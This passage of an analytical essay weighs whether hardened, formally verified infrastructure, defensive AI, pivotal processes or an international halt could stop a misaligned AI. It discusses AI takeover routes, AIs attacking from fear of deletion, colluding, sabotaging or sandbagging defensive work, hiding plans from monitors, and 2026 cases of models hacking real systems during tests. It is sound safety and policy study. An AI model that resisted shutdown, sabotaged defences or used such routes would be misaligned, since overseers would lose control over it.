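| All thirty at 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Twenty at 0.9999, ten at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Twenty perfect, ten at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
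| All thirty at 0.9999 | 0.997 | 0.97 |

These figures apply to accidents, but an intelligent attacker would look for the weakest system. Suppose an unsecured system has a 50 percent chance of withstanding an attacker that concentrates on it, while a secured one has a 99 percent chance. An attacker with a single attempt would choose an unsecured system, so the country's chance of holding is 50 percent whether engineers have secured none of its thirty systems or twenty of them. Securing all thirty raises it to 99 percent. If engineers have secured twenty and the attacker can try the other ten in turn, the chance that all ten hold is about one in a thousand.

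This calculation treats the loss of any one system as a disaster, but losing a bank or even a regional power grid would not end civilisation. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues in its "single domain theorem" that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to work out which domains would be enough. A sufficiently deadly pathogen might be, while a hacked payroll system would not. It therefore makes sense that Tegmark and Omohundro plan to begin with nuclear weapons and hazardous laboratories.

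Defenders do much better when an attacker has to get past several barriers in a row. If each of four barriers stops nine attacks in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But an AI might exploit something the barriers share, such as an official who can override them all. If it has a 5 percent chance of corrupting that official, it has at least a 5 percent chance of getting through, however good the barriers are. Defenders gain most from barriers that rely on different people and different technology.

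### Routes that nobody has listed

The thirty systems are only the ones people thought of. Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a powerful AI searches possibilities people don't, so they can't foresee all its options. Even if each listed system had a 0.9999 probability of withstanding attack, a 50 percent chance that the AI finds an unlisted route would reduce the probability that the whole defense holds from 0.997 to about 0.50.

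Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics they don't know. A superintelligence might similarly exploit facts about human brains that people have not discovered. He says it might not be able to beat a person at a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, but people should expect to lose in a complicated domain they understand poorly.

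A small verified program resembles noughts and crosses. People have defined every legal move and can show that none leads to a breach, so even a superintelligence couldn't find a winning one. The computer's hardware is less like a simple game. Manufacturers had sold memory chips for decades before researchers publicly showed, in 2014, that repeatedly reading one row could flip bits in a neighbouring row. An AI that understood physics better than people do might find more effects of this kind, and the proofs would not cover them.

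Biology and human behaviour are much less like a simple game. In Yudkowsky's story, an AI orders proteins by email and uses them to build nanomachines that multiply using sunlight and air, enter people's bloodstreams and kill everyone at once. DNA suppliers' screening software would probably pass the order, since the sequences need not resemble any known danger. Allowing only approved sequences could block the order, but would also block much ordinary research. Nobody has built machines like these, and Yudkowsky's confidence that they are possible is a weak point in the story. But he presents the story only as a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do, so ruling out nanomachines would not rule out other methods.

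An AI might not need new technology to cause a catastrophe. A skilled person can perhaps already start a terrible epidemic or feed false information to people who control nuclear weapons. An AI could attempt several such things at once, and unlike a virus, it could then use drones to pursue the survivors. It might wait because it would at first depend on people to run power stations and make chips, but some pessimists expect that dependence to last only years.

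It is hardest to stop a superintelligence from working through human helpers. The person who mixes the proteins doesn't know who is paying for the work, so a background check would find an honest laboratory worker. Yudkowsky adds that "human operators are not secure systems". People can give each operator less power, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, but they can't formally specify an operator's mind and prove that it resists deception.

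### Suppose the attacker is only about as capable as people

These problems are most worrying if the AI is far above human ability, but the first dangerous AI may not be that strong. An AI about as capable as skilled people might work faster than they do and run as many copies, but it would miss some of the routes a superintelligence would find, and some of its plans would fail.

It might also attack too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls a sudden assault by such an AI a "blitz" and gives several reasons to expect one:

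- An AI that expects its developer to delete or replace it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat.
- It may misjudge its own strength.
- It may want something less than control of the world, and cause a crisis while trying to get it.

In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat people if they first gained greater numbers and more resources, then acted together. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire with far fewer Spaniards than the empire had soldiers, partly by persuading local peoples to fight on his side. An AI could also find allies, and its opponents might not realise they were in a conflict.

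Hardening is particularly useful against this kind of adversary. To outnumber people, an AI needs computers to run its copies. If each copy takes over 1.5 new machines, on average, before defenders remove it, the number of copies grows. If better security blocks half of those takeovers, the average falls to 0.75 and the copies die out, much as cleaner air can end an epidemic. The AI could still rent machines with stolen money, so banks and data-centre companies would have to watch for that too.

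### When failure gives people a warning

An attack that fails can reveal the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After a failure, people identify and stop the AI with probability *d*; otherwise it tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

| | People catch the AI after 1 failure in 20 | People catch the AI after half of its failures |
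|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 10% chance of success | 69% | 18% |
| Each attempt has a 1% chance of success | 17% | 2% |

In this example, making attacks ten times less likely to succeed helps about as much as making failures ten times easier to notice, and doing both helps far more. This supports combining proof, which makes attacks more likely to fail, with monitoring, which makes failed attacks riskier for the attacker.

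The warning is useful only if people respond. Yudkowsky points out that after the Covid-19 pandemic, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. A serious AI attack with an identifiable culprit might provoke a stronger response, but nobody can count on that.

Hardening can also deter an attack. Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences don't have to guarantee a clean human victory. If an AI already has a powerful position, a high chance that its attack would partly fail gives it a strong reason not to try. Deterrence works less well on an AI that expects its developer to delete it soon, since it has little to lose. That AI would have to gamble, which at least gives people a chance to discover it before a stronger one appears.

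A patient AI would be more dangerous. It could avoid every attempt that might fail, make itself useful, and wait until people put it in charge of the monitoring.

Closing the easy routes also delays when an AI can succeed. Suppose AI ability doubles every year and hardening makes the easiest remaining route require eight times as much ability. The defenders then gain three doublings, or three years. If ability doubles every three months, they gain nine months. Either delay could be very valuable if people used it to make AI safe or agree on controls. Hardening would not help against an AI that was already strong enough for the harder route or had found another.

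### Will the defenders' AIs keep up?

Buterin was responding to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worst ending, an AI called Consensus-1 secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through the world's major cities in 2030, activates them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the few survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost unlimited power while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germicidal lamps and sensors.

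Buterin estimates that such defences could reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. Better air might cut transmission to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people might cut it to a third of that, and stronger natural immunity might cut the remainder by a third, for a combined factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. Without immunity or precautions, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others, so a factor of 18 is just enough to stop an outbreak from growing, but a factor of ten is not. Sensors that sequence all genetic material could also reveal a disease that spreads without symptoms. Buterin concedes that these biological defences would not cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes, although he thinks these threats are less suited to a sudden, complete victory.

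Similarly, he argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes. This is a good point about what superintelligence could achieve, but it doesn't show that those copies would work for the defenders, or that the owners of a power station would install the code in time.

Buterin's hopes depend on three conditions. The attacker must not control all the world's police and other physical security, be able to disable everyone's defences by hacking, or persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. To meet the third condition, he wants people to have AIs on their own devices that warn them about manipulation. Protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough in the short term. Yudkowsky has asked why, if defensive AI normally stays ahead,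 nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack. But he thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed, or sabotage their work. Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed tolerable, because an AI takeover would take years, and so would installing physical defences on a large scale.

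The answer depends heavily on how AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains that exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose one AI starts 10 percent ahead. If both double in capability every month, it is still 10 percent ahead a year later. But suppose instead that each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. By the time the follower is ten times as capable as when it started, the leader is eleven times as capable as the follower. Depending on the type of growth, a gap of a few months can therefore leave the follower modestly or hopelessly behind.

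By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one in December 2026. Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was improving itself rapidly, and if at least one of them had an AI with the right goals. But he expects that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

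The most serious weakness in the hope for defensive AI may be that people could own a thousand strong AIs and still have none they could safely rely on. Abram Demski, another participant in that discussion, noted that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so the models might share the same faults. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate and leave humanity out. He describes, for example, one AI approving another's dangerous design in return for half the universe.

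Demski adds that AIs would develop the defensive technology, and they could deliver a poor version or claim to have failed. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects while neglecting those that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and comparing them with 50 from human experts. An excellent human idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that people would still struggle to agree on whether the AI was hostile or just behaving slightly differently from how they wanted.

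Proof solves part of this problem. A proof checker has no goals, so an AI can't bribe it, and it rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them. But it can't detect whether an AI has withheld a proof it could have found, or has recommended a specification that leaves out the most important danger.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that tools from a hostile superintelligence would be unsafe even if people asked for mathematical proofs, because the AI could exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what the proofs meant. People can reduce the danger from bugs by running each proof through several small checkers written by different teams. It is much harder to guard against a requirement that only appears to ensure safety.

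### What would still hold against a far stronger AI?

Defenders can't count on an AI far more capable than they are to make mistakes they can exploit. Such an AI would have little reason to attack until it was almost certain to win, so people might get no useful warning. Closing easy routes of attack gains time, but this helps only if people use that time before the AI appears. Friendly AIs could still help substantially, but they would have to be trustworthy, nearly as capable as the attacker, and already in a position to act. Buterin himself accepts that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead.

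Correct proofs would still hold against a misaligned superintelligence. If a sealed machine can accept only signed commands, and its hardware behaves as the proof assumes, the superintelligence must obtain a valid signature or find another way to cause harm. Physical barriers such as air filters would also keep some of their value, because they work on unfamiliar pathogens.

These defences could make particular attacks impossible or difficult. They can't rule out every other attack, because nobody has a complete model of everything a superintelligence could do in the physical world. So hardened infrastructure might well stop a near-human AI. It would also make some attacks harder for a far superhuman AI, but there is no good reason to rely on it alone to stop one.

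Demski expects a superintelligence's actual method to be better than any plan people could describe in advance, so critics who name possible attacks and supporters who name defences may not settle the question. This makes Yudkowsky's claim hard to refute by answering his examples one at a time, but also hard to test, since no list of successful defences could be long enough to disprove it. Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the clean victory in *AI 2027*, though he still expects people to be in a grim position if a company and the American government trust a deceptive superintelligence.

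### The models that reached real systems in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Axios reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached real systems during safety tests. Meta then reported that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after a testing company made a configuration error (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

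The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the Anthropic cases all took place in tests built by the same partner. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and ran them without the cyberattack safeguards that released models have. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python code. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other organisations' systems.

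The models attacked because the exercise told them to, not because they had decided to escape. But the false instructions don't fully explain the attacks, because when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still carried out the attack. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned. It also found that the models kept to their assigned task, sometimes tried to stop it, never hid what they had done and never coordinated with other agents.

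The incidents are good evidence that today's systems are vulnerable. A mistake in setting up a test was enough to connect capable attackers to real companies, and proofs about a program's code would not have prevented it. A verified gateway could have stopped messages from leaving the test network, but only if every connection ran through it. A company with secure software can also still install something harmful from a public library, as the malicious package shows, so it would need to check new code as strictly as it checked its existing code.

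Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also modestly supports the idea that failures give people a chance to respond. It describes a new monitor that blocks an action when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic's review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of the company's own test software to reach outside systems it was not supposed to reach. Models had used configuration errors there, but without compromising anything outside.

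None of this shows how much harm a superintelligence could do. These models were following instructions in a test, and they left a record that let Anthropic find their attacks afterwards. An AI trying to take over would have good reason to keep its plans out of the transcripts.

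## Can many defensive steps replace one decisive act?

Hardened infrastructure alone is not a reliable defense against an AI far stronger than people. Somebody also has to stop others from building such an AI, at least until people know how to control one. Yudkowsky pictures one developer doing this with one powerful AI. Critch thinks many institutions could each do part of it, and hardening is half of what they do in his example.

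*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household gadgets, becomes far more secure, and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all, and a pivotal process with the same result if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch assumes for the sake of argument that the result would be enough.

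Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, and takes it as a reason for no single institution to attempt a pivotal act. A laboratory that planned to burn other people's GPUs would frighten its rivals into trying their own version first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would walk out with the AI on a thumb drive. A process that changes the world piece by piece causes less alarm. Critch calls it safer and more practical, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

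Yudkowsky replied that the example was too vague to judge. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten every system to be unhackable, even through flaws in memory chips. He also asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it left out the frightening parts.

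The hardening half of the immune system holds up fairly well under these questions. One commenter explained that to attack memory chips, an attacker must usually know the exact hardware and software and run code on the target for minutes or days without crashing it. A pump controller could be built to run no outside code and to have three computers vote on every decision, which would give an attacker no such opportunity.

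A detector of rogue AI could not be so simple, because it would have to take in data from other people's machines, tell a hostile AI from a human hacker, and accept updates as AIs changed. These requirements would give an attacker ways in. Mistakes would also be dangerous. The same commenter suspected that the pulse emitters would in practice be missiles, and asked what would happen if an American system flagged a computer in China or Russia. Owners can each harden their own systems, but shutting down other people's AIs requires authority over their computers.

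### Safer to attempt, or safer overall?

A commenter on Critch's post distinguishes two meanings of "safer". A plan can be less likely to cause a disaster itself, or it can reduce the chance of disaster from any cause. When the US Food and Drug Administration blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Likewise, a careful laboratory that refuses every drastic step may avoid causing the world's destruction, but a careless laboratory may still cause it later.

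The choice between a pivotal act and a pivotal process depends heavily on how dangerous other people's AIs are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pivotal act has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 50 percent chance of stopping all other dangerous AIs, and a 30 percent chance of achieving nothing. Suppose a pivotal process has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 40 percent chance of stopping the other AIs in time, and a 58 percent chance of achieving nothing.

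| Chance that another AI destroys the world if nobody stops it | Total risk with the act | Total risk with the process |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 19% |
| 80% | 44% | 48% |

The process is always much less likely than the act to cause the disaster. But once the danger from other AIs exceeds about 64 percent, the act leaves the world safer overall. This helps explain why MIRI's circle, which puts the danger above 90 percent, was reluctant to rule out pivotal acts. However, these numbers make the act look better than it should, because they are based on it working half the time, and Critch's point about frightened rivals is a reason to doubt that it would.

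Another commenter said that people who expect doom tend to favour gambles. The commenter who wrote the long reply rejected that description and compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. He expected an AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, so he worried about any extra step that slowed the most careful developers. His main complaint was that Critch made pivotal acts harder to discuss, which he thought would force people to plan one in a hurry if the world turned out to need it.

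His opponent thought the search for decisive acts made people overlook small shifts. Nobody would call a programme a pivotal act if it had an 80 percent chance each year of persuading a fifth of the remaining AI developers to take safety seriously. Yet after five years it would, on average, have persuaded 58 percent of all developers. That would change the industry greatly, although a single careless developer among the other 42 percent might still cause a catastrophe.

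### Leaving a hostile AI less to work with

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks AIs that do what people intend can reduce the danger without any single decisive act, by advancing AI safety research, demonstrating convincingly what an unsafe AI might do, and consuming the "free energy" that such an AI could have used to grow explosively.

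Free energy here means easy gains that nobody has taken, such as profitable work that no AI is doing, or computers and bank accounts that are easy to break into. Suppose a hostile AI starts with 1,000 copies and spends everything it earns or steals on running more. If it can grow by 50 percent a month, it will have about 130,000 copies after a year. If other AIs already do the profitable work and owners have secured their computers, it might grow by only 5 percent a month and have about 1,800. Securing computers removes much of what the AI could steal, so it contributes to Christiano's plan even though securing any one system isn't decisive.

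Christiano doesn't expect such measures to hold indefinitely. He agrees with Yudkowsky that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control. They disagree about the time before such AIs exist. Christiano expects that AIs will help greatly with safety research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and that people will be able to check the results, because checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field.

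Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky misjudges governments. A developer powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate anything else, so states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence and react strongly. Christiano concedes that persuading the world not to build powerful AI is a hard policy problem, and that countries have often failed at easier ones. He still puts the chance that ordinary policy succeeds much higher than Yudkowsky puts the chance that humanity survives.

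In spring 2026, *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compared the two men's lists with what had happened since and found that Christiano's had held up better. Developers do train AIs on many short tasks, as he expected, and AIs became useful as tools for human researchers long before they could do everything. The review adds that the phrase "pivotal act" misleads readers into thinking an AI must be extremely powerful to help at all.

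Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that AIs improve fastest at tasks that are easy to grade, such as programming, which also speeds up AI development, while conceptual safety research lags behind, though another pointed to published safety research that AIs had largely carried out themselves. The danger could also stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise steeply, so a few quiet years would be weak evidence of safety. A commenter who had spoken to Christiano reported that he now gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow transition, which he defines as one where the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A fast transition would leave much less time for small contributions to add up.

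Uneven progress has at least favoured hardening, because a proof checker makes proofs about as easy to grade as any work an AI can do. It is less encouraging for the parts of Christiano's plan that depend on understanding how AIs think.

Holden Karnofsky has described how small contributions might add up to safety. In his scenario, developers manage, perhaps partly by luck, to make roughly human-level AIs safe, and run enormous numbers of copies. The copies might find a cheap way to make stronger AIs safe, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments enforce strict standards, or patch security holes so well that people could contain even very capable AIs. Any of these could leave hostile AIs heavily outnumbered by safe ones, which could then help keep hostile AIs rare.

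Karnofsky expects the work to look messy up close, and compares it to a mosquito net that is full of holes but can still save someone from malaria. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 percent even if the field of AI safety hardly grows.

He takes three objections seriously but considers each less than 50 percent likely to be right:

- AI may go far beyond human ability before people have made good use of the human-level kind.
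- Even human-level AI may be hard to build without dangerous ambitions of its own.
- Attackers may have such an advantage that a few hostile AIs could defeat many safe ones.

The three arguments are more worrying together than separately. If each had an independent 40 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 22 percent. Even if most AIs are safe, someone could still build a hostile one, so the safe AIs' greater numbers help only while no hostile AI is far more capable than the rest.

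### Dalrymple's contained AI

Dalrymple took up the problem himself a year after Critch's post. His *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) contains 13 problems, and the third is "Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities". In other words, sharing the work among many institutions may not remove the need for a powerful AI. He agrees that dangerous capabilities will be required, and proposes to contain the AI's power instead of limiting it:

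- Before anybody trains a model large enough to be dangerous, engineers formally verify the computing environment that will isolate it. Dalrymple cites the HACMS drones as evidence that this is possible.
- People write a specification of what counts as a catastrophe, and perhaps of a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water.
- The AI searches for a plan inside its box. All that comes out is a much smaller control program, with a certificate that limits the probability of catastrophe.
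- The program stops after a set time unless people renew it.

People would check the specification and the scientific model behind it, which Dalrymple expects to be much simpler than the plan. They would not have to understand the plan itself, which might be far too complicated for them. Dalrymple would also limit the plan's complexity so that the AI couldn't hide a copy of itself in it.

Dalrymple's plan is meant to buy time. Specifying the absence of a catastrophe is hard, but he thinks it is easier than specifying everything people value, and people could work on that harder problem with less risk once the world was protected from catastrophe. The plan is not a weak pivotal act, because the AI in the box would be dangerous if it got out. It assumes, as Yudkowsky does, that the job takes an AI that powerful, but it relies on the box and the certificate for safety, whereas Yudkowsky thinks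 developers must make the AI itself trustworthy.

A commenter doubted that anyone could check a model of the world in enough detail, even in principle. Dalrymple agreed that existing methods would not scale well and that building the world model was the hard part. But if the AI could not find a strong enough certificate, its program would stay in the box. He called this kind of failure "a flop rather than a foom". It would do no harm itself, but it would leave the world exposed to the next developer.

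Dalrymple also lists the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, possibly after stealing it. He proposes a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use, enforced by monitoring. His plan therefore depends on international agreement from the start, because the limit has to hold other developers back while engineers build the box, the world model and the specification. In 2023 he hoped governments would control large amounts of computing hardware as they control very dangerous substances. ARIA has since lost confidence that agreement on gatekeepers will come in time.

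Countries would also have to agree on what the contained AI should do. Dalrymple wants to collect specifications from everyone affected and use a bargaining rule to find a fair compromise. The rule starts from what each person could expect if a randomly chosen person decided everything. Another commenter objected that a few fanatics who wanted to torture all heretics would make this starting point so terrible that everyone else would concede a lot to avoid it. The result would depend heavily on the bargaining rule, and no proof can show which rule is fair.

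Few researchers seem to be working on the problem. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, which sorts research programmes by Dalrymple's list, found one that addresses the need for dangerous capabilities and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

### Are certified chips a weak pivotal act?

Tegmark and Omohundro's chips are the hardening proposal's best candidate for replacing a decisive act, because they would prevent dangerous AIs as well as protect against them. The chips would run only certified programs, and factories would sell only chips with this check built in.

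Whether the chips meet Yudkowsky's three conditions depends on what a certificate must establish. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the program meets safety standards. A simpler lock would require only a signature from an authority that had approved the program, perhaps because its training stayed below an agreed size.

| Condition | Chip requires a proof of safety | Chip requires a signature |
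|---|---|---|
| Is the AI that people use passively safe? | Doubtful | Yes |
| Does the plan stop every later AI from destroying the world? | Only if nearly all powerful chips have the lock and the standard is right | Only if nearly all powerful chips have the lock and the authority never approves a dangerous program |
| Do people need AI for it? | Probably | Hardly |

The lock that requires a proof has trouble meeting the first condition because nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose AI is safe, and an AI able to rewrite itself as provable code may already have to be an AGI. The lock that requires a signature avoids this problem, but engineers could design it without advanced AI. So the proposal still faces Yudkowsky's dilemma, because the only version that needs advanced AI may need a dangerous one.

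Either lock also depends on being installed in all powerful hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that normal political processes can stop people from running open or leaked models on whatever hardware they can get. But their own remedy starts with a political decision, because someone has to require every supplier of powerful hardware to install the lock. A country that refused could make chips without it. It could also take locked chips apart, and Tegmark and Omohundro say that proving a device detects every physically possible form of tampering is still an unsolved problem.

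The signature version is therefore best described as a treaty with technical enforcement. If the treaty worked, it would make the world just as safe as a weak pivotal act would. Yudkowsky's third condition matters only for his claim that an AI weak enough to be safe can't make the world safe on people's behalf.

Verified AI might still make such a treaty easier to reach. Suppose the United States and China would both accept a limit on AI training if each could be sure the other was keeping it. Each could require the lock's design to come with a proof and run that proof through its own checker, so neither would have to trust the other's engineers or the AI that wrote the proof. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips matched the design. If distrust is the main obstacle, proofs that are easy to produce could help people do something they could not do before, which comes close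 to meeting the third condition. But proofs wouldn't help if either government didn't want a limit in the first place.

The limit would also have to be something a machine can measure, such as the number of operations a chip performs. Judging what those operations are for is much harder. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledges how difficult it is to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones.

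### MIRI's proposed halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that an agreement not to build dangerous AI would only postpone the danger unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty published by his institute, tries to stop both. It proposes a halt led by the United States and China, perhaps for decades, until people can build superintelligence safely.

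The draft would ban any new training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together were worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

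An H100 performs perhaps 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Somebody who secretly linked 100 of these 16-chip clusters could reach the upper limit in two weeks if linking them caused no slowdown. The draft therefore also restricts research on training AI across many sites, on more efficient chips, and on methods that need less computing power. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a training run that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today would fall under the upper limit in just over two years.

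Enforcement would begin with the few companies that design and make advanced chips. Inspectors could visit suspected sites at short notice, and whistleblowers would have protected ways to report violations. States could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. This is effectively MIRI's answer to the question Yudkowsky asked Critch about countries that refuse.

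The halt looks much more like Critch's process than burning all GPUs. MIRI expects the two leading countries to start with modest steps, such as tracking chips and notifying each other of large training runs, then test ways of verifying limits and later bring in other countries. A halt also needs wide participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

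Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan people would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but say that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* is more optimistic about what states can do, judging that existing governments could hold back AI development for more than two years if they were serious, even as methods improved.

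Political interest has grown since the draft appeared. In September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to build it. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, but asked for practical solutions. It would take much more than bills and speeches to put inspectors in data centres, and a ban in one country would gain only as much time as its rivals needed to catch up.

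### Where the two sides now agree

MIRI and the supporters of hardening now want several of the same things. MIRI says a halt would give the world time to make critical infrastructure more resilient, and the first step it proposes includes a promise by the United States and China not to use AI for cyberattacks on that infrastructure. Tegmark and Omohundro, Dalrymple, and Buterin all want some control over powerful chips as well as better defences. None of them expects secure power stations and banks to stop a company elsewhere from training a dangerous model.

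A halt would also leave most of the tools for hardening in place. MIRI's draft restricts new training but lets people keep using existing AI. These models can already write proofs about real software, and they could keep doing so throughout the halt. If governments halted later, defenders would have better models, but the models in circulation would also be more dangerous.

The two sides still disagree about whether any plan without a halt is acceptable. Scher and colleagues mention plans to strengthen defenders early, including Buterin's, but say the "only acceptable solution" is to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely. ARIA doubts that countries will reach agreement in time, and if those doubts are justified, MIRI's plan may come too late. But the defences that ARIA funds will not be enough if MIRI is right about superintelligence.

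Christiano's plan conflicts with the halt more directly. He wants increasingly capable AIs to speed up safety research, whereas MIRI's draft is meant to stop progress before AIs can automate AI research. An AI that could do most of the work of making its successors safe could probably do most of the work of making them more powerful too. MIRI would rather leave safety research to people and the models they already have, even if it takes decades.
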